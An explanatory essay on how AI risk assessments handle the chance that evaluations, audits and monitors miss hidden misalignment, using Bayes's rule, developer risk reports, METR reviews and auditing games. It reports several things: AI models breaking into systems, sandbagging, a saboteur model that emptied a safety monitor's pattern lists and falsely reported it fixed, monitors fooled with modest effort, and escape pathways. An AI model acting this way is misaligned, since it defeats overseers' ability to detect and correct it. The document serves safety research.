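# How AI risk models represent the chance that tests and monitors miss hidden misalignment

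## What a missed detection is and how it changes a risk estimate

Hidden misalignment is a tendency, not revealed by ordinary use, for an AI system to act against the intentions of its developer or users. Developers look for it before and after they release a model, and when they find nothing serious, they give that as one reason to think the model is safe. A missed detection, or miss, occurs when the misalignment is present but the check reports nothing. Statisticians call this a false negative. Estimating the risk from an AI system requires a figure for the chance of a miss, because how much a check that finds nothing should lower the estimate depends on that chance.

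*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach to advanced AI, counts a system as misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. The paper uses "knowingly" very broadly and includes cases where the model doesn't try to hide what it does. Misalignment can therefore be hidden without being concealed, because nobody has put the model in the situation that brings it out. This definition fits four incidents, investigated by Claude's developer Anthropic, in which Claude broke into real computer systems during security exercises. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence and judged the behaviour unlikely to arise in ordinary use.

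### Evaluations, audits and runtime monitors

In an evaluation, the developer tests a system on set tasks or scenarios and scores its behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its flagship model, describes a simple example. OpenAI gives the model a task that would normally require a web search when the search tool is unavailable, then counts how often the final answer fails to admit that the tool was unavailable.

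An audit is an open-ended investigation of one model, usually before release, in which the investigators decide for themselves where to dig. They might interrupt the model halfway through a task to ask what it thinks it is doing, then alter the evidence in front of it and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic used both techniques after its incidents. (A pre-release auditor has the harder job, since no incident has yet shown where to look.)

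A runtime monitor is a person or program that reviews a system's actions or reasoning while the system is in use. OpenAI runs one on all of Astra's tool use for outside users. Shah and colleagues include monitoring in a second line of defence, meant to prevent severe harm even if training has produced a misaligned model.

A check gives a clean result when it flags nothing. OpenAI got a clean result for Astra on a test built from very difficult hacking exercises. The test placed a decoy target in the systems surrounding each exercise, which a well-behaved model should leave alone. Astra never mounted a substantial attack on the decoy, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 55.4% of the time at its highest reasoning setting. OpenAI adds that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world.

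How much a check's result establishes depends on two rates. Sensitivity is the probability that the check flags a system, given that the system is misaligned; the miss rate is one minus sensitivity. The false alarm rate is the probability that the check flags a system that is not misaligned. Neither rate is much use alone. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that an instrument can reach full detection by flagging everything, so its audit protocol calls for a false-flag rate alongside the detection figure.

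### Bayes's rule for a clean result

Write π for the prior, or base rate: the probability, before the check, that the system is misaligned. Write *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the false alarm rate. A clean result can come about in two ways. The system is misaligned and the check misses it, with probability π(1 − *s*), or the system is fine and the check raises no false alarm, with probability (1 − π)(1 − *f*). Bayes's rule takes the first as a share of the total:

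$$P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

Suppose the prior is 10%, the sensitivity 80% and the false alarm rate 5%. These numbers are illustrative; no one has measured them for a real model. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are misaligned, and the check flags 80 of them and misses 20. Of the other 900, it wrongly flags 45 and passes 855. Of the 875 models that pass, 20 are misaligned, so a clean result lowers the probability of misalignment from 10% to about 2.3%.

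Now keep everything else the same and vary the sensitivity.

| Sensitivity | Misaligned models missed, out of 100 | Chance of misalignment after a clean result | Share of all 1,000 models that pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 85.5% |
| 80% | 20 | 2.3% | 87.5% |
| 30% | 70 | 7.6% | 92.5% |
| 5% | 95 | 10% | 95% |

In the bottom row, sensitivity equals the false alarm rate, so the check flags misaligned models as often as it flags good ones. A clean result therefore leaves the probability of misalignment at 10%.

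The same rule is easier to use with odds. A clean result multiplies the odds of misalignment by (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*), which is about 0.21 in the 80% case, 0.74 in the 30% case and 1 in the 5% case. This multiplier is the same for every prior, so the resulting probability still depends on the prior. With the 80% check, a prior of 1% drops to 0.2% and a prior of 50% drops to 17%, so two people who agree about the check can still disagree about how likely it is that a model that passed is misaligned.

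The risk after a clean result is the probability that the model is misaligned despite that result, multiplied by the chance that a misaligned model that passed the check goes on to cause serious harm. If that chance were 10% (again an illustrative figure), the risk would be 0.23% at 80% sensitivity, 0.76% at 30% and 1% at 5%. Strictly, the 10% should describe only the misaligned models that the check missed. These may well be more dangerous than the average misaligned model, since whatever got them past one check could help them past the next.

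Measured rates can be much worse than a sensitivity of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had a human expert run AI safety experiments, some honestly and some with deliberate sabotage, and asked 25 auditors to identify the sabotaged ones. Counting a suspicion of 50% or more as a flag, the auditors flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged cases and 17 of 49 honest ones, a sensitivity of 55% and a false alarm rate of 35%. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if only 1% of projects were sabotaged, about 1.6% of flagged audits would involve real sabotage. By the same arithmetic, an audit that raised no flag would lower the probability of sabotage from 1% to 0.7%, or from 10% to 7.2%.

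The same data also show why the calculation must include the false alarm rate. Lowering the threshold for a flag to 30% suspicion raises sensitivity to 82%, slightly better than the good check in the worked example. But it also raises the false alarm rate to 73%, so a clean result lowers a 10% prior only to about 7%. These auditors were judging research projects by a single human saboteur, so the rates do not transfer to audits of models.

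### Why a pass rate is not a sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance that a check flags a system, given that the system is misaligned, and that condition is easy to overlook. A developer who has run a check on many ordinary models knows what share passed. The developer can't calculate sensitivity from that share alone, because the models that passed are an unknown mix of misaligned models the check missed and good models it rightly passed.

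A 95% pass rate is what we would expect if no model were misaligned and the check had 80% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate. We would also expect it if one model in ten were misaligned and the check were worthless, as in the bottom row of the table. We therefore can't distinguish these cases by the pass rate. Nor is a high pass rate necessarily good news, because more models pass as the check gets worse going down the table. Measuring sensitivity requires running the check on systems already known to be misaligned. In practice, these are mostly model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known problem. It is still in dispute which sensitivity figure to use for a real pre-release assessment.

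A second mistake is to treat the miss rate, which is the chance that a misaligned model passes, as the chance that a passing model is misaligned. In the worked example, the first is 20% and the second is 2.3%. If the prior probability of misalignment is high enough, the second is larger than the first.

### Missing a model and missing an action

The checks described so far judge the whole model. A runtime monitor usually judges something smaller, such as one action or one stretch of work. *Are Aligned Large Language Models Still Misaligned?* (2026) defines its measures for individual outputs, as the share of misaligned outputs that at least one automated test flags and the share of aligned outputs that the tests wrongly flag. It calls the first "coverage", which in monitoring more often means the share of activity a monitor sees at all. Both measures are reasonable, but neither is the *s*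 in the formula above, which applies to the whole model.

A check can be good at catching single bad actions and poor at catching misaligned models, or the reverse. In OpenAI's decoy test, each attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had about a 45% chance of showing no substantial attack, but someone who ran the test dozens of times would almost certainly have noticed the tendency to attack. A check that often misses single bad actions can still identify a misaligned model, provided the model keeps misbehaving and somebody follows up the flags.

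A check can flag a case of sabotage without finding every flaw the sabotage introduced. In one of the sabotaged projects that Shenoy and colleagues studied, four of five auditors fully identified one major flaw and the fifth partly identified it, but none found the other two major flaws. Across all the sabotaged projects, auditors fully identified a specific flaw in 27 of 155 opportunities, or 17%. If a risk model assumes that the developer repairs whatever the check finds, 17% is closer to the right detection rate than the 55% for flagging the case.

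The timing of detection also matters. In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository people use to install most Python software. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but by then 15 outside systems had installed it.

### Four sources of a miss

The simplest cause of a missed detection is too few tests. A hundred trials will usually miss a tendency that appears in one situation in a thousand, and no number of trials will reveal a tendency that needs a situation nobody thought to build. Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. Its pre-release auditing did not find misalignment as severe as that seen in the incidents. Anthropic has since added tests of this kind but thinks other gaps are likely to remain.

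A system may also behave differently when someone is testing it, either because it recognises the test or because it underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Adding more tests of the same kind does not help much, since the model can pass all of them for the same reason. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, quotes OpenAI's assessment that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". That assessment puts OpenAI's check for covert sandbagging somewhere near the bottom row of the table.

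An overseer can have the evidence and still be too weak to recognise it. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to become harder as the gap between the system's abilities and the overseer's widens. Anthropic found a case that has more to do with persuasion than with ability. When it ran several monitors over the records of its incidents, its new live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. But a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this.

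Harmful actions can also be missed because nobody looked at the activity that contained them. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude might have reached the internet, and reported three incidents. The search had left out a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for an outside investigator. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. Improving a monitor doesn't help it detect harm in activity it doesn't cover. If a monitor covers 70% of what a system does, and harmful actions are equally common in the rest, then even a perfect monitor catches at most 70% of them.

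A risk model that does not distinguish these four kinds of miss will tend to treat every miss as the first kind, because that kind is easy to model mathematically, with a miss rate that falls as more tests are run. More tests may barely reduce the miss rate for the other three.

### Leaving the miss out, or fixing it in place

Few modellers would write "sensitivity = 100%" in a risk model, but they assume it implicitly when they count only the problems that the checks found and the developer didn't fix. If sensitivity *s* is 1, Bayes's rule gives a zero probability of misalignment after a clean result for any prior below 100%, even 90%.

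*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) demonstrates this mistake in a toy model with parameters chosen for illustration. In it, an AI model produces four categories of failure as it grows. The developer's regular checks find three of these, which the developer corrects, but never find the fourth, deception. Observed alignment, the share of detected failures that the developer has dealt with, is therefore 100% at every size. True alignment is the same share calculated over all failures, including undetected ones. Among the failures that arise at a given size, it falls from 90.0% for the smallest model to 47.8% for one with a million weights. It falls because Canale assumes that deception grows fastest. Observed alignment would stay at 100% without that assumption, because it leaves out the failures that the checks miss.

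The second, subtler mistake is to include the miss rate but treat it as constant. For example, a developer might measure 80% sensitivity on one generation of models and use the same number for the next. If the true sensitivity has dropped to 30%, the risk model still returns 2.3% when the correct estimate is 7.6%.

Canale's toy model also covers this case if we add an audit that finds each hidden failure with probability *p*. If the developer has corrected *C* failures and *U* remain hidden, true alignment is *C*/(*C* + *U*), while the audit gives on average about *C*/(*C* + *pU*). With *p* fixed at 0.8, the audited figure is roughly 92% for the smallest model and 53% for the large one. Both figures are too high, but they fall as true alignment falls, so a developer tracking them would see that alignment was getting worse. If *p* declines as the model grows, the audited figure can stay roughly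 flat while true alignment goes to zero.

A developer who knows the current detection rate, *p*, can estimate the total number of hidden failures by dividing the number found by *p*. If the developer uses an outdated rate of 0.8 when the real rate is 0.2, the estimate will be only a quarter of the true total. Canale therefore proposes measuring the detection rate again at each model size and for each category of failure, using known, planted failures, but cautions that these may be easier to find than natural ones.

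## How published risk assessments use the miss probability

In its Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic breaks the expected harm from misaligned models into parts and rates most of them in words such as "low" and "very low". Much of the argument depends on a miss rate, though no part is labeled as one. The report covers Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model, Model 2, which Anthropic considers slightly more capable overall. Anthropic has no plan to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

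Anthropic limits the assessment to eight pathways to catastrophe and excludes honest mistakes by the model. For example, a model might deliberately do poor safety research, write a backdoor into code for a later model to use, poison that later model's training data, or copy itself out of the company's control. It might also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

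### How Anthropic divides up the expected harm

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* reviews the Anthropic document of the same name, taking its definitions and claims one at a time. Anthropic defines misalignment as a property of a model's particular computation in a particular context. The computation must be able to influence the model's output, and it must be one that a fully informed, reasonable person would object to, but it doesn't have to be observable. Scheming within a single pass through the network counts even if the output looks harmless, so the misalignment that Anthropic aims to estimate includes whatever its checks miss.

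Anthropic calls misalignment "known" if it has reason to think the misalignment exists, and "unknown" otherwise. Pervasive misalignment occurs across a broad range of inputs, so it should show up during training or evaluation. Context-dependent misalignment occurs only under conditions narrow enough that training and evaluation could plausibly miss it. Anthropic calls either kind severe if it could contribute to one of the eight pathways.

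Write *K* for known misalignment, *P* for unknown severe pervasive misalignment and *C* for unknown severe context-dependent misalignment. The expected harm through the eight pathways is then

$$R = R_K + R_P + R_C, \qquad R_i = p_i \times h_i \times u_i$$

where *p* is the probability that misalignment of that kind occurs, *h* is the expected harm if it does, and *u* is the fraction of that harm that Anthropic's safeguards fail to prevent. Mowshowitz calls both steps accounting identities. They are true by definition, and the difficulty lies in estimating the terms.

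| Kind of misalignment | Probability, *p* | Expected harm, *h* | Fraction not prevented, *u* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, rated together with *h* | Low, rated together with *p* | Low |

The argument about pervasive misalignment depends almost entirely on *p*. Anthropic doesn't rate how much harm such a model would do, and claims only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent that harm. Mowshowitz disputes even this, arguing that if unknown pervasive misalignment exists, the checks have already failed to detect it, so Anthropic is unlikely to have prevented the harm. He has a point, because *u*, like the chance of serious harm in the earlier calculation, should describe only the models that the checks missed.

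This sum leaves out harm through pathways beyond the eight, as well as harm from misalignment that a person or another model engineered on purpose. Anthropic rates both as low.

### The covert-capability claim as a stand-in for sensitivity

The probability that unknown misalignment exists, *p*, is conditional on the checks having found nothing, so it depends on how sensitive they are. Anthropic doesn't give a figure for that sensitivity. It relies instead on the first claim in its argument, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A covert capability is a model's ability to secretly undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to assess and restrain it. If models lack that ability, severe misalignment should have left signs, and Anthropic hasn't seen any.

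The evidence for the claim comes largely from tests of the abilities a model would need to hide misalignment. Current models do badly at reasoning without writing the reasoning down, at keeping things out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions and at misbehaving only when it is safe to do so. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now. But he points out that the evidence comes from evaluations, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise and respond to accordingly. This makes the argument somewhat circular, because a model that was good at hiding things could also defeat the tests of that ability. Anthropic also lists among its concerns that it may have misjudged covert capabilities.

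Mowshowitz is also more worried than Anthropic that developers who know what an alignment assessment measures will end up training models to pass it. Claude raises the same worry in its review of the document, which Anthropic included. Such training could lower the assessment's sensitivity without teaching the model to deceive.

Even a model that can't hide anything can pass if no test includes the situation that triggers its misbehaviour, as happened before Anthropic's four security incidents. The covert-capability claim therefore rules out only one cause of misses.

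### What fails if models can hide more than Anthropic thinks

Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if its models had strong covert capabilities. Some would fail more completely than others.

If models could hide misalignment from tests, the "very low" rating for pervasive misalignment would lose the most support. Anthropic reasons that its earlier, less capable models had similar training and showed no severe pervasive misalignment, so Mythos 5 and Model 2 probably don't have it either. If the earlier models could have hidden it, their clean record is much weaker evidence, and so are the alignment assessments of the new models. Anthropic also points out that when its researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the misbehaviour wasn't subtle, and they doubt that ordinary training would produce misalignment on that scale. This evidence is about how misalignment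 arises, so it keeps some value even if Mythos 5 is good at hiding misalignment. However, Anthropic has become less confident in it since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

For context-dependent misalignment, Anthropic uses weaker versions of the same arguments. It also argues that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models aren't capable enough. But a model that could reliably fool its overseers would already have some of the abilities that this argument assumes it lacks. Mowshowitz doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than pervasive misalignment, because the context might be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it.

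The argument that safeguards would prevent most of the harm has four steps: a misaligned model would make many harmful attempts, many of those would occur in activity that monitors cover, the monitors would detect at least one, and Anthropic would then respond. A model with strong covert capabilities could make fewer attempts, choose activity that the monitors don't cover, and disguise what it did. Anthropic could respond as well as before, but it would have fewer detections to respond to.

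Even the rating for known misalignment is less secure if models can hide their misbehaviour. Anthropic considers the expected harm low because the misbehaviour it has seen appears to come from models trying to do well at their tasks, but it may have seen only the milder misbehaviour, which models failed to hide or didn't bother to hide. The claim that eight pathways are enough hardly depends on covert capabilities. The case on engineered misalignment depends on Anthropic's checks only for its argument that a backdoor would be hard to insert undetected, and not for its argument that few people would want to cause a catastrophe.

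An example with illustrative numbers shows how quickly these effects add up. Suppose that checks catch 90% of the misaligned models that can't hide their misalignment and 10% of those that can, and that safeguards fail to prevent 20% of the harm from the first kind and 90% of the harm from the second. The prior is 10% and the false alarm rate is 5%, as in the earlier example.

| Share of misaligned models that can hide | Overall sensitivity | Chance of misalignment after a clean result | Harm not prevented, for missed models | Product of the last two |
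| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 86% | 1.6% | 43% | 0.7% |
| 30% | 66% | 3.8% | 76% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 5.5% | 83% | 4.6% |

The product is *p* × *u* and leaves out the size of the harm. It roughly quadruples between the top two rows, while the chance of misalignment only slightly more than doubles, because the ability to hide misalignment weakens both the checks and the safeguards.

In the top row, only 5% of misaligned models can hide, but they make up 32% of the misaligned models that the checks miss. An assessor who estimated *u* for misaligned models in general would get 24% instead of the correct 43%, and would understate the product by almost half.

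### Earlier reports and METR's review

Anthropic has relied on limits to its models' covert capabilities for some time, although it has organised the argument differently from one report to the next. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models that Anthropic had deployed as of summer 2025 and found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Anthropic argued its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope. Extending the result is safe only if the scope excludes models that are better at hiding. Otherwise, it wrongly assumes that the sensitivity measured on one generation holds for the next.

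Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) presents the model's inability to undermine the alignment assessment as a separate claim, the third of four. Anthropic supported it partly with the model's limited reliability on complex tasks. Anthropic's company-wide *Risk Report*, published the same month, has the same structure. Separating this claim from the assessment's findings is useful because a reviewer can accept that the assessment found little and still question whether it missed something.

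In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) agreed with the overall conclusion but marked as "Uncertain" the claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals. It questioned whether Anthropic's tests were sensitive enough to detect such goals if the model had them. METR had seen nonpublic evidence from Anthropic, and it also drew on its own measurements of how long a task the model can complete, which inform its impressions of the model's capabilities and willingness to cheat. These measurements are relevant to whether a model could hide something, but they don't give a detection rate for the tests.

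METR also put weight on the weeks that Opus 4.6 had spent in public use without a major incident. Deployment is another check, with its own chance of missing misalignment. Weeks of heavy use would probably expose a model that misbehaves often and clumsily, but would be much less likely to expose one that misbehaves only in rare circumstances or is waiting to misbehave. The lack of incidents is therefore strongest as evidence against pervasive misalignment, and even that conclusion depends on the model not being good at hiding.

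Anthropic revised the report during the review and sent METR a new version on 3 March. METR (2026) reviewed the new version separately and published both reviews, with an appendix on the differences. It expected the public version to be updated to resemble the new one in content.

The next assessment, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), replaced the four claims with two "pillars". The alignment pillar is an estimate of the risk that the model attempts something harmful, and the monitoring and security pillar is an estimate of the risk that an attempt succeeds. Anthropic describes the sources of evidence as "often independent", but both pillars rely on its tests of covert capability. If those tests underestimate the model's ability to hide, both estimates are too low, as in the worked example, and multiplying them makes the error worse.

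Anthropic acknowledges in this update that the value of its clean record as evidence depends heavily on its models' covert capabilities. A misaligned model might decide that it couldn't risk getting caught and do nothing noticeable for many months after release, so its good behaviour would not be sufficient evidence of alignment. Anthropic thinks this is very unlikely for models up to Opus 4.6 because their covert capabilities are limited. It gave the record of earlier models less weight than before because Mythos Preview was a bigger jump in capability than previous releases. It also had less confidence in its experiments on deliberately misaligned models, which had used the much weaker Claude Sonnet 4.

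The update describes at least one check that missed problems. Before training, Anthropic screens its training environments for ways that a model could earn reward by cheating. The screening found numerous problems, which Anthropic fixed, but it also let through some environments that it should have caught. Anthropic had not measured how effective the screening was, so its miss rate is unknown. Anthropic rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It added that errors it had found in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes would be unacceptable for more capable models.

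### From "very low" to "low"

In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

It's unclear which term the incidents should have changed. Claude concealed nothing in Anthropic's own incidents, so they are weaker evidence of covert capabilities than of gaps in Anthropic's checks. Mowshowitz stresses the gaps. Anthropic argues that it would notice if its models went badly wrong, yet it found these incidents only in a retrospective search prompted by events at OpenAI. On this reading, the incidents should raise both *p* and *u* for unknown misalignment, particularly the context-dependent kind. Anthropic instead adjusted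 the total, so we can't tell whether, or how far, it lowered its estimate of its ability to detect problems.

Mowshowitz considers "low" the minimum risk level that the evidence supports and would lean towards "medium". He expected stronger arguments from Anthropic, and reading the ones it gave made him modestly less confident that the risk is low.

### METR's approach: means, motive and opportunity

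METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, assessed AI agents in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. It examined whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, in which agents run without the company's permission or control. METR concluded that they plausibly had all three for a minimal rogue deployment but couldn't have made one highly robust.

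A conclusion of this kind depends less on the alignment tests. Some examples of relevant misbehaviour are enough for an assessor to say that an agent plausibly has a motive, but to say that agents almost certainly have no such motive, the assessor needs to know how often the tests would miss one. The reassuring part of METR's finding is that the agents lacked the ability to keep a rogue deployment going against serious opposition. A good alignment score has no bearing on that conclusion, but missed detections still matter because a model that sandbagged would look less able than it is.

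METR's approach also has a narrower scope. The Frontier Risk Report leaves out indirect ways for AI to undermine human control, which seem to include several of Anthropic's eight pathways, such as sandbagging on safety research. We therefore can't treat the two assessments as estimates of the same number.

METR has tested one step in the argument directly. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model and trying to get past the software that monitors Anthropic's AI agents. According to METR's June progress report (METR, 2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also had access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR infers that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors. This is reassuring as long as models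 have to write their plans where a monitor can read them. A model that could plan out of the monitors' view would be in much the same position as the researcher, so METR's inference depends on the same assumption about covert capabilities as Anthropic's argument.

### Verbal ratings and explicit probabilities

Assessors have good reasons to use words for these ratings. Nobody has measured the sensitivity of a full pre-release assessment on real misaligned models, and a figure such as 0.3% would give the false impression that someone had. Words also let an assessor allow for doubts that don't belong to any particular term in the risk model, as Anthropic did in August. Two reviewers can also agree that a risk is very low without first settling whether they mean one in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

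That last advantage is also the main weakness, because a reader can't tell from a change in the rating whether the risk rose by a tenth or by a factor of ten. Mowshowitz doesn't think a strict definition separates "very low" from "low" or "medium". In April the risk rose but the rating stayed at "very low". In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the executive summary of its system card for Mythos 5 and its sibling Fable 5, which had given the alignment risk as "low" where the body gave it as "very low". Two months later, "low" became the official rating.

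A "very low" rating can also rest on very different kinds of evidence. In February, Anthropic also argued that the risk of its models automating research and development, a separate question from misalignment, was "very low". It relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026). Anthropic has since raised its February rating for biological risk from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* attributes the change to platforms for collecting human feedback, which the original assessment omitted.

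Verbal risk ratings are also hard to add. Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low". A total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so, as Mowshowitz points out, the overall risk must be at least "low" whatever the other claims establish. Yet Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported an overall rating of "very low". The conflict would have been hard to overlook if both ratings had been numbers.

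Anthropic does use a number for the size of the harm. Its April update gives a rise of 50% or more in the likelihood of a transformative global catastrophe as an example of a very large increase in risk. If that likelihood started at 2% (an illustrative figure), it would rise to at least 3%. Giving at least a range for the probability of such an increase would be consistent with this.

A sensible compromise would be to keep the verbal rating and publish the point at which it would change. If "very low" meant a product of less than 1% in the worked example, the rating would hold only while fewer than about 8.5% of misaligned models could hide from the checks. Both figures could be useful even if they were imprecise. A reviewer who doubts the covert-capability claim could argue about whether 8.5% is too optimistic, and Anthropic would know what its tests of covert capability had to show.

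## Estimating sensitivity from auditing games

Anthropic gives no figure for the sensitivity of its pre-release assessments. The most direct way to estimate it is an auditing game, in which investigators examine a model without knowing what problem, if any, someone has planted in it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out that the truth is often unknown when misalignment arises naturally, which is why organisers plant problems.

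The organisers train a model organism to have a particular problem. Investigators who don't know what the problem is then get a fixed set of tools and a time limit, and report what they find. The share of planted problems they catch across enough different models is an estimate of sensitivity. Some of the models should be benign, and the investigators shouldn't know which ones. The share of benign models they flag is an estimate of the false alarm rate.

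The organisers also have to decide in advance what counts as a detection. Investigators can often tell that something is wrong before they can say what it is, as Shenoy and colleagues' auditors could with the sabotaged research projects.

Later games build on one that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to please reward models, the automated graders that score a language model's answers during training, and then trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. The fourth team had no access to the model's weights or training data. The game couldn't measure a false alarm rate because its only model was misaligned.

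### A human auditor and an automated one

Anthropic has since run a game that included benign models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic.

To make a saboteur, the researchers told a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and let it plan in a private scratchpad. They then deleted the instruction and the scratchpad and trained the model on what was left. Two of the saboteurs were trained on examples produced under an instruction to be subtle, and the third on examples in which the model did as much damage as it could. The researchers call all three "overt" because they didn't train them to evade the audit. One saboteur, asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing,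 emptied the lists of patterns the monitor used to spot deception and self-preservation, then reported that the monitor was fixed.

The audit began with Petri, an automated agent that tests a model in many invented scenarios and scores its behavior. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five models correctly, giving each saboteur more than a 97% chance of being a saboteur and each benign model less than a 50% chance.

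Petri's own summaries and average scores exposed only the most destructive saboteur. Its transcripts also contained clear sabotage and statements of intent by the other two. Petri's notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged this evidence, but it got lost when Petri combined thousands of transcripts into one report. As an illustration, if a saboteur scores 10 for misbehaviour in 10 of 2,000 transcripts and 1 in the rest, its average is 1.045, which is too close to 1 to stand out. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

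The averages were also hard to interpret because the benign models behaved erratically. These models showed more general misalignment than the released Sonnet 4.5, and the two subtler saboteurs didn't stand out from them. Treutlein and colleagues say that all three saboteurs would have been trivial to find if the benign models had behaved as well as the released model. The automated auditor's score of one out of three therefore depends partly on which models the researchers chose for comparison.

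### Detection rates in AuditBench

Human auditing games are slow, and the same people can't play the same game blind twice. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) had only one team of investigators, who couldn't repeat the game blind, so it gives no detection rate. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human investigators with an AI agent, which could repeat an audit any number of times with no memory of earlier attempts.

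The researchers planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They trained four models to have each behaviour, 56 in all. Half learned it from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess. The weaker method had the model imitate denials, and the stronger one also penalised confessions. The investigator agent examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses each time. A run counted as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour.

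| Condition | Share of runs that identified the behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat only, all models | 35.5% |
| Chat plus automated text completion, all models | 58.0% |
| Chat plus summaries of Petri transcripts, all models | 30.9% |
| Chat plus honesty steering, all models | 22.3% |
| Average over tools, document-trained models with weaker training against confession | 51.3% |
| Average over tools, conversation-trained models with stronger training against confession | 22.2% |

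The best tool was text completion, in which the model continues raw text outside any chat. In its automated form, a second model writes many varied openings and the agent gets all the results. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on document-trained models. But on the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most did worse than chat.

Some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. When the agent had to write its own openings for the text completion tool, it never used the tool in two thirds of runs. Honesty steering, which alters a model's internal activations to make it more truthful, led models to admit to misalignment they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. In other runs the agent had the right clue but couldn't work out what it meant. For example,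 when a model's planted behaviour was cheating on programming tests, one tool pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding.

A risk model should therefore use the detection rate of the whole audit, including whoever reads the tool's output. Using the rate at which the tool's output contains evidence would overestimate sensitivity, as it would have for Petri in the saboteur test.

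Putting AuditBench's 35.5% into Bayes's rule also requires a false-alarm rate, which AuditBench can't provide because every model in it has a planted behaviour. The agent makes ten guesses about every model, so it would make ten about a benign one too. A developer would have to decide how confident the agent must be before a guess counts as a flag, then use that threshold to measure the detection rate again and the false-alarm rate on benign models.

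### Turning counts into a distribution

Catching three saboteurs out of three doesn't mean that sensitivity is 100%. An audit that catches 80% of saboteurs would catch three in a row about half the time. To see which sensitivities fit the result, we can start with a uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and update it on the count. After *k* detections in *n* misaligned models, the result is a beta distribution:

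$$s \sim \text{Beta}(k+1,\; n-k+1), \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

The mean estimate of sensitivity is the detection rate after adding one imaginary detection and one imaginary miss to the real data. For three detections out of three, it is 4/5, or 80%. When the auditors have caught all $n$ saboteurs, the probability that sensitivity lies below $x$ is $x^{n+1}$. For $n = 3$, the 5th percentile is therefore $0.05^{1/4}$, or 47%, which means there is a 5% chance that the audit catches fewer than 47% of saboteurs like these.

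The table puts both results from the saboteur test into the earlier example, with its illustrative 10% prior and 5% false alarm rate.

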